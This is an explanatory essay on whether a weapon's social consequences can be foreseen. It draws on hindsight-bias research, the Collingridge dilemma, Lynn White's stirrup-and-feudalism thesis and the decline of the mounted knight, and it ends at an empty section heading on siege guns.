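# Can a weapon's social consequences be foreseen before it is used?

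## What foreseeing a weapon's effects means

Historians and social theorists have credited new weapons with creating and destroying social orders. Some attribute the rise of the feudal lord to the stirrup and the lord's decline to gunpowder, and many hold that the atomic bomb has kept the great powers from fighting one another since 1945. These claims rely on hindsight. People who design, fund or try to restrict weapons have to act before the effects are known, so whether such effects can be foreseen is a practical question for them.

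A weapon can do exactly what its makers expected and still change society in ways nobody expected. An inventor may know a gun's range and rate of fire but have no idea how the gun will affect taxes, voting rights or the standing of the local landowner. So it is hard to say whether the inventor "foresaw the effects" without specifying which effects.

### Three kinds of forecast

Take an invented weapon, the engine-stopper: a box that two soldiers can carry and that stalls every motor within two kilometres.

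A technical forecast is a prediction of what a device will be able to do and when, for example that a portable device will be able to stall a lorry at two kilometres within ten years. Engineers can debate that forecast using physics, prototypes and the price of parts, and a day of tests on a range will show whether it was right.

A military effect is a change in how armies fight battles and wars. For example, a box that disables engines might stop tanks and lorries from approaching a defended line, so that attackers go back to walking and campaigns slow down. Whether this happens depends on people as well as the box. The enemy may shield its engines, and an army that owns the box may leave it in a depot because nobody trained crews to use it.

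A weapon's social consequences are the changes it causes in who holds power, how people live or how states organise themselves. For example, a weapon that slows military campaigns could make armies need far more foot soldiers, leading governments to offer conscripts land, pensions or the vote. The same weapon could also let provincial militias keep out the capital's motorised police, weakening the central state. These would be quite different societies, even though the weapon slowed campaigns in both.

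Uncertainty also compounds with each step. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure that the engine-stopper will work, 60 percent sure that it will have the intended military effect if it works, and 30 percent sure that this effect will lead to pensions and votes. The probability of all three is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 16 percent. (Pensions and votes might still come about some other way, but the engine-stopper would not have caused them.) Someone can therefore be excellent at forecasting whether a weapon will work but poor at forecasting its military and social effects.

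### Dual-use technology

The engine-stopper's effects are harder to trace if it also has a peaceful use. People call a technology dual-use in two senses, and often switch between them. They may mean that it serves both civilian and military ends, or that it serves both beneficial and harmful ones. The senses overlap, but a military use can be beneficial, as when radar warns a city of bombers, and a civilian use can be harmful, as when someone uses a pesticide to poison a person.

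The older sense of "dual use" refers to civilian and military uses. The philosopher Martin Hähnel (2024) explains in *Conceptualizing dual use* that the term comes from export control, where officials decide which goods may leave a country. The European Union's 2021 export regulation keeps that meaning, covering goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, and expressly including items that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Hähnel finds the other sense, which refers to beneficial and harmful uses, in newspapers and, in a more careful form, in moral philosophy, where the user's purposes matter more than the item's properties.

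Suppose now that a road-safety firm develops the engine-stopper to halt runaway lorries. Police forces and haulage companies buy thousands, the parts come from ordinary radio suppliers, and mechanics in many countries learn to repair and adjust the sets. An observer can no longer infer much about a buyer's intentions from a purchase. The person who eventually turns the device into a weapon may be a stranger to the firm, working years later with a component that did not exist when the firm started. Anyone can foresee that a device that stops lorries will also stop army lorries, so Hähnel's claim that it is impossible to predict which piece of theoretical knowledge somebody will use, when and for what, is too strong for many cases, but it fits the less obvious ones.

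Civilian use also makes a weapon's effects harder to identify afterwards. If road haulage shrinks and railway towns grow rich, a historian has to work out how much of that came from use by armies and how much from use by traffic police. This is harder for broader technologies, on which scholarship is thin. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the major theories of military innovation deal with fairly narrow technologies and leave aside general-purpose ones such as electricity.

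### When a forecast is fair to score

Old books and letters contain many remarks that look prophetic. Four conditions separate the ones that deserve credit.

To count as foresight, a prediction of a weapon's social effects must have been made before the weapon was used, and a dated document should show this. The prediction must be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "governments that adopt the weapon will extend the vote to conscripts" rather than "the weapon will transform society." It must also name something observable and give some idea of when it will happen, so that it can be checked. Whoever cites the prediction must not have picked it because it came true.

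The last condition is the easiest to break. Suppose 200 writers each publish a different guess about a new weapon, and each guess has a one in fifty chance of coming true. On average, four will come true. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. A later reader who finds only a writer who guessed correctly will mistake luck for foresight. The reader can guard against this by looking for the other 199 writers' guesses, or at least for the same writer's other predictions.

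Forecasts stated as probabilities are also hard to prove wrong. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003) gives the example of someone who puts the chance of a thermonuclear war in the 1960s at 7 percent. The absence of war refutes only an estimate of 100 percent. One probability for one event is almost impossible to score, so researchers who measure accuracy want many forecasts.

### Hindsight bias

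The psychologist Fischhoff raised the point in a 1975 paper (reprinted in 2003) that is better known for its experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. He gave students in Israel a short account of the war that the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of four possible endings as true. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

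Among the English-speaking students, those who saw no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Students who were told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among those who saw no ending. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four stories. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

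The ending also changed which facts looked important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated this detail as highly relevant if they believed the British had won, but not if they believed the Gurkhas had. In much the same way, a sentence in an inventor's letters can look like a warning to a historian who knows the weapon's later effects.

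Trying to ignore the outcome did not help much. When Fischhoff asked a new set of students to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points too likely. Others, who had to guess what uninformed students had said, overestimated by 8.7 points. Anyone who judges what a dead inventor should have foreseen is making the same kind of guess. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people estimated the odds of possible events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union and later tried to recall their estimates. They remembered being more confident than they had been about whatever they believed had happened, which makes memoirs poor evidence of foresight.

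In *Hindsight bias*, a later retrospective, Fischhoff recalls that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced the original research. Wohlstetter had shown how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that were buried in noise before the attack.

FORRT's atlas of repeated experiments lists three replications of *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found the bias again. The atlas records the other two replications as failures, including one by Seda and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that the 1975 experiment replicates poorly. Given these mixed results, it would be unwise to assume that the bias is always 10.8 points. Even if it is smaller than Fischhoff measured, the case for relying on dated documents is strong, because people would still remember lucky guesses.

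### Technological determinism

Fischhoff called the bias "creeping determinism", a largely unconscious sense that things had to turn out as they did. Technological determinism is the view, which people can hold openly, that a technology by itself brings about particular social changes. It would mean that every society that acquires the engine-stopper ends up with, say, a weaker central government.

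If a weapon determined the kind of society that adopted it, forecasting would be much easier, because one could predict the future society by studying the weapon. This strict view can be tested by comparing societies that get the same weapon. If one extends the vote while another breaks up into provinces, the strict view is wrong. Such differences are compatible with a milder view, in which the weapon narrows the range of outcomes and people's choices settle the rest. A weapon may make some arrangements easier and others harder, and states that refuse an effective weapon may lose wars to states that adopt it, so that over a long period the survivors come to resemble one another.

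The historian Melvin Kranzberg said that technology is "neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *War and Technology* (2009) starts from that remark and argues that military machines, like any other technology, do good or ill depending on what people choose to do with them. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* describes a similar view, that societies shape their technologies, as the academic consensus. It contrasts this with public figures' talk of artificial intelligence as a force to which humans can only adapt.

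Walton (2019) observes in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that military historians have generally sidestepped the concept of technological determinism and can slip into deterministic explanations without stating them. The sentence "the new gun ended the old aristocracy" is one such explanation. It makes any forecast about the gun look better than it was, because it leaves out the landowners, ministers and taxpayers whose decisions the forecaster would also have had to predict.

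### Why deliberate action has unexpected results

Most forecasts of social consequences go wrong over those decisions, and the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard account of why. His 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", is almost unanimously credited with starting the sociological debate, according to Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*. The article deals with action in general, but the reasons it gives apply easily to weapons.

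Ignorance is the most obvious obstacle to foresight. The facts may not exist yet, or the result may depend on so many interacting circumstances that nobody could gather the facts about them in time. Another obstacle is error, when people misread facts they already have. Merton thought they often did this out of habit, assuming that what worked before would work again, as when a general staff plans for the engine-stopper as if it were an improved landmine.

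Another reason is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the intended result so badly that they do not look at the others. A ministry that expects an invasion in the spring, for example, will not commission a study of provincial politics. Basic values can have a similar effect, because someone who acts from duty may consider the consequences irrelevant. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and thrift produce wealth that then erodes the austerity behind them. In both cases the consequences may still have been foreseeable, which affects how responsible a developer is for effects that a more careful person would have expected.

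The remaining reason is the self-defeating forecast, a prediction that fails because people acted on it. Merton's example was Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer, which encouraged them to organise, and their organisations slowed the process he had predicted. Similarly, an officer might warn that the provinces will use the engine-stopper to defy the capital, and the government might respond by locking every set in a central arsenal, so that no province rebels.

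The officer's forecast was false, but the officer understood the weapon better than anyone, so it seems wrong to count the forecast simply as a miss. However, anyone whose forecast fails can claim that the warning prevented the outcome, so the claim needs evidence that somebody with power read the warning and changed course because of it. The officer could have avoided most of this problem by adding "unless the government keeps the sets under guard" to the forecast.

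### The Collingridge dilemma

A warning helps only if it arrives while people can still act on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that it usually arrives too late. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as writing that in a technology's early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and that by the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma.

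*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they could not anticipate the problems of polluted air or leaded petrol. Later everyone knew about those problems, but by then other technologies had grown up around the car, and changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Weapons become entrenched through factories, training and war plans, and also through rivals. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge thought competition, including between states, narrows the options, because everyone races to improve the same technology and stops looking at alternatives.

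Collingridge had little faith in better prediction. He advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that this advice still requires prediction, because being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend without some estimate of how bad the mistakes will be. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy adds that ignorance comes in degrees, and that people in 1990, who had the petrol car to go by, could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. The effects of a weapon that resembles an older one should likewise be easier to forecast.

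*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. For weapons, the assumption about power looks weakest. It requires somebody who could steer the technology, but a government that gives up the engine-stopper can't decide whether its neighbour does. The timing problem may also be worse than Collingridge supposed. Drivers and pedestrians learned what cars do by living with them every day, whereas an army can buy a weapon, build its plans around it and store it for thirty years before anyone sees what it does in a war.

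## The stirrup and heavy cavalry

A stirrup is a loop of leather or metal that hangs from a saddle and supports a rider's foot. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White Jr. argued that the stirrup's arrival among the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, gave rise to heavy cavalry (armoured horsemen who fight at close quarters, such as medieval knights). He argued that these horsemen in turn gave rise to the social order called feudalism.

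No prediction of these changes survives from the eighth century, so the stirrup can't be used to test whether people foresaw a weapon's consequences. Its consequences are hard to establish even with hindsight.

### White's chain of causes

White's argument has five links:

1. Stirrups brace a rider, who can then take a heavy impact without falling off.
2. A braced rider can charge with a lance held under the arm, so that the weight of horse and rider drives the blow. Historians call this mounted shock combat.
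3. Men who fight this way need strong horses, armour and long training, all of which are expensive.
4. Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks until 741, saw the stirrup's potential, took land from the Church and granted it to warriors who would serve him on horseback.
5. These warriors became a landed aristocracy, and the terms on which they held their land became feudalism.

As with the engine-stopper, each added link makes the whole chain less likely. If each of the five links is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chain is only about 33 percent likely.

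Much of White's argument predates him. In 1887, the German legal historian Heinrich Brunner proposed that feudalism was a side effect of the Franks' turn to mounted shock combat (Gans, 2002, *The Great Stirrup Controversy*). Brunner thought that Martel saw the need for cavalry at the battle of Poitiers in 732, when the Franks drove off Muslim raiders from Spain. According to an essay by the historian Alex Roland for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), White could not accept this because Martel had started confiscating Church land before the battle, so the battle could not have been the reason for the confiscations.

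White kept the rest of Brunner's theory and made the stirrup its new keystone. *The Stirrup Controversy* (Sloan, 1994) quotes him as writing that Brunner's "magnificent structure of hypotheses stands, save its keystone".

Written sources from Martel's time say little about riding equipment, so White relied on archaeology. One clue was the appearance of spears with crossbars. According to Lienhard, an engineer who presents a series on the history of technology, a lance with a galloping horse behind it could go right through a victim, and the rider would lose the lance unless a crossbar stopped it. White also traced finds of stirrups across Asia and Europe and dated their arrival among the Franks to Martel's reign.

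MIT OpenCourseWare's *Student Book Review* (2016) describes the stirrup as the only remaining logical solution that White could find. This argument by elimination depends on White having considered every plausible alternative, and his critics later proposed several that he had not included.

### What feudalism means

Jessica Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* describes feudalism as historians understood it in the 1960s. A lord granted land, called a fief, to a follower, called a vassal. In return the vassal swore personal loyalty and owed military service, usually as a mounted warrior who supplied his own equipment. Most lords were also vassals of someone above them, in a hierarchy that ran from the king down to the poorest knight. This gave rulers an army when they had little central government.

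Many historians now doubt that a feudal system existed. Elizabeth Brown argued in a 1974 article, "The Tyranny of a Construct", that the word "feudalism" led scholars to force very different local arrangements into one model. In *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994), Susan Reynolds traced much of the model to lawyers who worked long after the period it supposedly described. Early medieval landowners held property on many kinds of terms, and Reynolds found little evidence that fiefs and vassalage formed a single institution in Martel's day.

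White's last link is hard to test because historians disagree about whether the outcome happened at all. This disagreement does not affect the narrower claim that the cost of mounted shock combat led Frankish rulers to give land to horsemen.

### When the Franks began to charge

The first major attack on White came in 1963, in Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton's article "Technical Determinism". Sawyer, who wrote the part on the stirrup, objected that it made new methods of fighting possible but not inevitable, so its arrival could not by itself explain why the Franks changed their army or their society.

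In 1970 Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach searched the written sources for the sudden shift from infantry to cavalry under Martel that White's theory required. Bachrach concluded that Martel and his sons did not rely on cavalry to decide their battles. *Warfare and Society in the Carolingian Ostmark* (2010) quotes this conclusion and uses it to question the usual account of how the feudal aristocracy arose. Bullough and Bachrach also observed that mounted shock combat would have been impractical in many situations Frankish armies faced. According to Hemming, their two articles largely demolished the support for White's theory.

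Later research on cavalry makes the sudden shift look even less likely. In *Combat Training for Horse and Rider in the Early Middle Ages*, Gassmann (2018) finds that European armies had fielded genuine cavalry continuously since late antiquity, so Martel did not need to invent it. At Poitiers the Franks fought entirely on foot. Soldiers of the following generations trained to fight on horseback or on foot, as the commander required, and spent far more time on raids and sieges than in the open battles where a massed charge would be useful.

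The dates of the stirrup also fit poorly with White's account. Hemming notes in *Sources & Suggestions for Further Research* that the archaeologist Florin Curta has documented metal stirrups in central Europe from the first half of the seventh century. They belonged to the Avars, a people from the Asian steppe. Some of the Franks' neighbours therefore had stirrups about a century before Martel supposedly grasped what they could do. Yet evidence that western Europeans used them is sparse until well into the ninth century, long after Martel's death.

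Philippe Contamine, a French historian of medieval war, concluded in 1980 that the whole process was slow and patchy. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but did not use them against the Normans at Hastings in 1066. On the Bayeux Tapestry, made soon afterwards, some Norman knights have no stirrups. Hemming describes in *The Technological Advantages of the Stirrup* how some of the knights with stirrups throw their lances, some stab downwards at men on foot, and some hold their lances level under the arm.

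Historians disagree about when mounted shock combat first appeared in its full form. Ann Hyland, a historian and horse trainer, favours the battle of Lechfeld in 955, where the German king Otto defeated the Magyars. Others favour the First Crusade, which began in 1096. The technique was famous by the 1140s, when the Byzantine princess Anna Comnena wrote that a mounted Frank could "make a hole in the walls of Babylon".

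So White was right that mounted shock combat became a formidable way to fight. But Martel was handing out land in the 730s, and even on Hyland's date, the supposed cause of those grants came two centuries later.

### The saddle experiments

White's first link is a claim about horses and riders, so people can test it today. Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, did so almost by accident. In 1984, while preparing a short book about a Roman cavalryman, he found that most scholars thought the Romans had no true saddle and that their horsemen could do little without stirrups, so he decided to build a saddle and ride it.

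Connolly's *The Roman Saddle*, a paper in Dawson's *Roman Military Equipment* (1987), describes the reconstruction of a Roman cavalry saddle. Connolly shaped a wooden frame to fit a pony about 142 centimetres tall, the average size of the horse skeletons at a Roman cavalry fort in Germany. He copied the cover's pattern from leather pieces excavated in the Netherlands and took the dimensions of the back from bronze fittings found at another German site. The finished saddle had four stiff horns, two that curved over the rider's thighs and two that supported the hips from behind.

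Connolly then tried the saddle with a seven-kilogram shield and a copy of a Roman cavalry sword just over a metre long. The horns kept the swing of the sword from pulling the rider off. The rider could lean out, strike at a target almost two metres away and push the left thigh against a front horn to get back into the seat. Connolly wrote that the horns did almost exactly the same job as stirrups, and that scholars would have to reconsider the view that shock tactics were impossible without stirrups.

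A rider who can cut with a sword without stirrups may still be unable to charge with a lance. Hyland went beyond sword cuts, riding her own horses with one of Connolly's saddles, and found that a rider could use a thrusting spear effectively without stirrups. Hemming regards the two sets of tests as conclusive proof that riders don't need stirrups for high-impact combat, including thrusts with a heavy lance. That seems too strong, because a rider who thrusts a spear by arm does not take the full force of a galloping horse. Hemming also warns, in describing mounted shock combat, that the impact would unseat a lancer who had no stirrups.

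Later riders have been less comfortable in Connolly's saddle design than he was. *Alternative Reconstruction of a First Century AD Roman Cavalry Saddle* includes a survey of 40 re-enactors who used it. They generally felt stable, even at a gallop, but lacked the confidence to lean out far with a sword, lance or bow. In a follow-up trial on a mechanical horse, riders complained that the wooden side boards stopped them from wrapping their legs around the horse. Nobody knows whether Roman saddles had such boards, since excavators have found only one piece of wood that might come from a saddle frame. A Roman who had trained for years in a better saddle may have been able to do much more than a modern hobbyist can.

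Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell addressed White's question more directly in 2016 by comparing the force of lance blows by riders with and without stirrups. Stirrups added less than 30 percent, whereas the war saddles and lance rests of the fifteenth century doubled the energy that reached the target. Stirrups probably helped lancers, but they were one improvement among several, and their effect was hardly large enough to cause the reorganisation of a kingdom.

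### Other explanations for the landed warrior

Even if White had been right about everything up to the rise of heavy cavalry, his claim that cavalry led to feudalism would still need defending. The best way to test it is to look at other societies that had the same equipment.

Sloan, reviewing the military literature, points out that heavily armoured horsemen fought outside France without stirrups long before 700, and that after 700 other societies had armoured cavalry with stirrups but no feudalism. The Byzantine Empire, for instance, kept a professional army. Steppe peoples brought stirrups into Bulgaria and Hungary but went on fighting mainly as mounted archers, so stirrups did not always lead even to the lance charge. If stirrups had been enough to produce feudalism, all the places that had them should have become feudal.

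Some historians have reversed cause and effect, arguing that a society that already favoured a few powerful men adopted heavy cavalry because it suited those men. Hans Delbrück, a German military historian who wrote around 1900, thought that effective infantry depends on discipline and on a society that teaches it. On this view, the Frankish warriors prized individual combat, so they chose the equipment that made a single fighter strongest and set him above everyone else.

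The English historian Charles Oman gave more weight to the Vikings. Their raids were sudden and local, and a royal army usually arrived too late, so people turned to nearby strongmen who kept armed riders. Sloan points out that White mentions the Vikings only in a section on crop rotation. Oman's explanation fits the ninth century better than the 730s, and it implies that the breakdown of central defence mattered more than any riding equipment.

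None of these accounts has won general agreement, and historians are still researching the origins of lordship. Hyun Jin Kim recently proposed that many of its features derive from the political traditions of Inner Asia.

### White's defence

White had tried to guard against the charge of determinism. He called the stirrup a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction between other ingredients. Roland spells out the analogy in an essay for FPRI. On this view, feudalism formed when the stirrup was added to the ingredients already present in Frankish society, and a society with other ingredients would have turned out differently. White also wrote that a new device only opens a door and that people decide whether to go through it.

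Sawyer said nearly the same in reply. Both men believed that the stirrup made changes possible but not inevitable. They disagreed over whether White's story respected that principle, and parts of it did not. In his conclusion, White claims that few inventions "have had so catalytic an influence on history" and that the needs of the new warfare "found expression" in a new form of society. A reader could easily take that to mean that the stirrup created that society.

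Roland had already examined the dispute in a 2003 article, "Once More into the Stirrups", and judged that critics had often misread White on determinism by overlooking his careful qualifications. He also thought White was partly to blame, because the book grew out of public lectures, where speakers tend to exaggerate, and because White wrote so well that people remembered the flourishes. The University of Houston's *Revisiting Stirrups* reports that Roland also concluded that the critics had reasserted the importance of White's thesis while correcting its errors. They did show that the question was worth asking, but that does not make White's theory right.

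The defence also does not address the problem of dates. A catalyst has to be present when the reaction happens, so if few of Martel's horsemen used stirrups, the stirrup neither caused nor catalysed his land grants. White never answered Bullough and Bachrach on this, and according to a survey by the historian Kelly DeVries, nobody else had done so by 1992.

Roland's own criticism is that White asked who chose to go through the open door but not who had opened it. People who want a new weapon often pay others to develop it, so the choices begin before the weapon exists.

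Despite all this, the simple version has survived. Hemming quotes the 2021 edition of an undergraduate textbook that still describes the stirrup as leading directly to a reliance on cavalry, a class of full-time fighters and the bonds between lords and vassals.

### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Little evidence survives of what people thought of stirrups when they were new, and none of it suggests that they foresaw feudalism. Early English and French words for stirrups meant something like "climbing strap", which suggests that people first valued them as a way to get onto a horse. Sloan cites the historian David Nicolle's view that Arab riders generally despised leather stirrups as a sign of weakness, although a governor in the east made his troops adopt iron ones in the late seventh century.

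Suppose a Frankish monk had written in 730, "Within a hundred years, the stirrup will give the land to men on horseback." White would have called this a brilliant forecast. Bachrach would have said it was wrong about the stirrup, whoever ended up with the land, and Reynolds might have asked which kinds of landholding the monk meant. Almost thirteen centuries later, historians would still disagree about whether the monk was right. A forecast that most Frankish horsemen would use stirrups by 830 would be easier to check, because archaeologists can count stirrups, but it would probably have been wrong.

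White's weaker claim would not have helped the monk much. "The stirrup will open new possibilities" would have been true whether the Franks became knights, mounted archers or infantry who rode to battle and dismounted to fight. A forecaster needs to know which possibility is more likely, and the image of the open door doesn't help with that. It does sensibly suggest studying the society as well as the device. But if Oman was right, one of the main causes was the Viking raids, which did not reach the Frankish kingdom until the end of the century.

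In a 1973 address to the American Historical Association, published as *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* (White, 1974), White asked how much a far-sighted medieval "futurologist" could have known about the effects of new inventions. He did not include the stirrup among his examples, but several of them show how much a forecaster might have foreseen.

The spinning wheel reached Europe in the thirteenth century and made thread cheaper. White thought that a good merchant could have predicted a boom in linen, and that a clever analyst might have predicted more linen rags and therefore cheaper rag paper. Cheap paper then left the scribe's wages as the main cost of a book, which gave inventors a reason to look for a mechanical way of writing. White doubted that even the keenest analyst could have predicted the printing press from the spinning wheel.

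The social effects of eyeglasses, which an Italian invented in the 1280s, were easy to forecast. Older clerks, teachers and merchants could keep reading later in life, so they would keep their posts and younger men would wait for promotion. White considered this a sound prediction, but the disasters of the fourteenth century, including the Black Death, killed so many people of all ages that promotion became faster.

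## Gunpowder and the decline of the mounted knight

No forecast about the stirrup survives, but many people wrote about guns while they were still fairly new. Europeans learned to make gunpowder in the thirteenth century and were firing guns in war by about 1330. In the familiar story, guns made the mounted knight obsolete. A commoner with a handgun could kill a nobleman in full armour, a king with cannon could knock down the nobleman's castle, and royal governments took over from feudal lords.

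The part about castles holds up better than the part about armour, and hardly anyone predicted either.

### What people expected of guns

The French essayist Michel de Montaigne thought little of the pistol. In *On War Horses*, which he probably wrote in 1572, he complained that a shot from a wheellock, which makes sparks by spinning a steel wheel against a stone, depends on the powder, stone and wheel all working. He trusted a sword more because he held it in his own hand. He thought that once soldiers got used to the noise, the pistol was "a weapon of very little execution", and he hoped people would one day stop using it.

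Montaigne's complaint about reliability was reasonable, but he was expressing a hope more than a forecast. He did not consider whether gunsmiths might fix the faults.

About half a century earlier, the Florentine political writer Niccolò Machiavelli had disputed a forecast that wars would in time be fought with artillery alone. In *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*, he called this opinion "entirely false". He argued that large guns were hard to aim, so most shots flew over the infantry or fell short, and that foot soldiers could lie down while the guns fired, then run forward and capture them. He cited the battle of Novara in 1513, where Swiss infantry with no cavalry or guns of their own routed a French army that had artillery behind fortifications. He could also name only two commanders whom artillery had killed in 24 years of Italian wars.

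Machiavelli took guns much more seriously in sieges. He wrote that no wall could withstand them for more than a few days, and that the defenders of a small town were lost unless they had room to dig ditches and build earthworks behind the breach. He thought guns helped attackers more than defenders, and since the Romans usually attacked, he concluded that artillery would have made their conquests easier.

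He was right about the walls of his day. The forecast he rejected is harder to judge because nobody gave it a date. It was still wrong in 1600, but someone who watched the bombardments of 1916 might have thought it was nearly right.

Neither man, in these passages, asked what guns would do to lords, taxes or kings. The historian J. R. Hale surveyed opinion more widely in a 1966 essay, "Gunpowder and the Renaissance". According to *French and English Acceptance of Medieval Gunpowder Weaponry* (2013), Hale concluded that people from the fourteenth to the sixteenth century had on the whole rejected guns, and that by the early seventeenth century "ideals had given ground to the arguments of fact". But someone could call the gun devilish or unmanly without foreseeing who would hold power once everyone owned one.

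Historians disagree about how much people at the time noticed gunpowder's importance. DeVries (1992) writes in *Early modern military technology* that writers of the period explained the end of the medieval world by the revival of classical learning, the growth of cities or the voyages of exploration, and that only a few seemed impressed by guns. However, Fletcher (2026) finds in *The Firearm Revolution* that people in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries often named gunpowder alongside print as an important new technology. Both may be right, since it is easier to list gunpowder among the great inventions than to say what it changed.

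The clearest statement about the political effects of guns, quoted in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (Rogers, 1993), comes from the Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini, who saw what French siege guns did in Italy from 1494. Before then, he wrote, sieges were so slow that a ruler "could hardly be dispossessed". Afterwards, "whenever the open country was lost, the state was lost with it". Guicciardini explains well how a military effect became a political one, but he wrote after the event.

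### How foot soldiers beat knights without guns

Knights began losing to foot soldiers while guns were still rare and weak. At Courtrai in 1302, Flemish townsmen with pikes and clubs killed about a thousand French knights. The Scots beat English cavalry at Bannockburn in 1314, and the Swiss beat the Austrians at Morgarten in 1315.

Rogers warns against making too much of these early victories. The French horses floundered in swampy ground at Courtrai, the English had similar trouble at Bannockburn, and the Swiss ambushed their enemies in a mountain pass. On better ground, French knights could still beat the Flemings, as they did at Cassel in 1328. Rogers regards Laupen, in 1339, as new because Swiss infantry defeated both cavalry and infantry there on an open field. Seven years later at Crécy, English archers and dismounted men-at-arms (soldiers with a knight's equipment) heavily defeated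 a French army about three times the size of their own. Rogers calls this change the Infantry Revolution.

Mounted knights declined partly because they were expensive to equip and pay. In the mid-thirteenth century a knight's horses, armour and weapons cost about £32, more than a foot archer earned in ten years. In the early fifteenth century an archer could buy a bow, arrows, a sword, a helmet and body armour for £1 6s 8d, and a crossbowman could equip himself for as little as 15s 4d. Equipping one knight therefore cost as much as equipping 24 archers or about 42 crossbowmen, though these ratios are rough because the prices come from different centuries. There was a similar gap in wages. In 1326 an English knight earned two shillings a day, twelve times the twopence a foot soldier earned.

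Even when a weapon was cheap, a ruler could not always find soldiers able to use it. The English longbow was about six feet long, and archers drew it to the ear instead of the chest, so it stored roughly 50 percent more energy than the older, shorter bow. A typical war bow took about 100 pounds of force to draw, and some took 180. Archers needed years of practice to build that strength, and the skeletons of some Tudor archers have twisted spines. England had trained such men through decades of war with the Scots and Welsh. French kings repeatedly tried to train their own archers and failed.

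Some historians dispute that the knight was obsolete by 1350. In *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective*, Ayton and Price point out that armourers responded with full plate for man and horse, and with the lance rest, which let a rider carry a heavier lance. Heavy cavalry remained the core of every major fifteenth-century army. When Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494 with the best siege guns in Europe, armoured horsemen still made up at least half of his army, according to Peifer's *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*.

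Over the next fifty years, infantry who combined pikes with handguns made cavalry charges too dangerous, and by the middle of the sixteenth century foot soldiers outnumbered horsemen by six to one in the French field army. But in much of eastern Europe, where conditions suited horsemen better, cavalry remained dominant almost until the eighteenth century.

As the knight's charge disappeared from battle, noblemen became the officers of the new armies and went on owning land. A forecaster who predicted in 1500 that guns would drive knights from the battlefield would have been right about western Europe, but badly wrong to add that the nobility would disappear too.

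### Archers and the House of Commons

Rogers thinks the Infantry Revolution also had social consequences and helped the English Commons, the part of Parliament that represented the shires and towns. The timing gives this view some support. English archers proved themselves in a string of battles between 1332 and 1340, and the first record of the Commons meeting separately from the Lords is from 1341. In the following years the Commons regularly demanded political concessions in return for taxes. Rogers also notes that a man with an income of forty shillings a year from land was legally obliged to own a bow, and that the same income later qualified a man to vote in county elections.

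He does not claim that the link was simple. Kings needed the Commons' money at least as much as they needed archers, and most members of the Commons were gentry, not bowmen. But he argues that wealth alone would not have been enough, because a king can take money from people who can't defend themselves. In 1381, English rebels, most of them with longbows, rose against a poll tax. They failed to win many of their demands, but the government dropped the tax.

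The voting rule is weaker evidence than it looks. Parliament introduced it in 1429, 83 years after Crécy, to exclude poorer men from elections they had been taking part in. If military service had given these men a claim to the vote, the rule partly withdrew it.

Events in France also count against any general rule that the use of archers leads to parliaments. Ayton and Price observe that the Hundred Years' War, which England and France fought on and off from 1337 to 1453, strengthened Parliament in England and the king in France. England already had a national assembly that could bargain over taxes, while France had regional assemblies that could not stop the king from raising taxes.

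Charles VI of France, who reigned from 1380, seems to have foreseen this kind of effect. He tried to make all his subjects train with the bow, but dropped the plan when he realised that the common archers, if they ever gathered together, would be "more powerful than the princes and nobles". By acting on this forecast, the king may have kept it from coming true, since the archers never gathered. However, the story comes from a chronicler who wrote decades later and may have attributed some of his own hindsight to the king.

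Nobody seems to have predicted how much bloodier war would become. In a Flemish war of 1127 that involved about a thousand knights, the enemy killed only one. Knights preferred to capture one another, since a prisoner could bring a large ransom. Changes in who fought and with what weapons undermined the customs that had kept noblemen alive. Common foot soldiers were worth little as prisoners and felt no fellowship with knights. A pikeman who broke formation to take a captive also put everyone near him in danger. At Agincourt in 1415, more than 1,600 French knights died.

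### Siege guns and royal power

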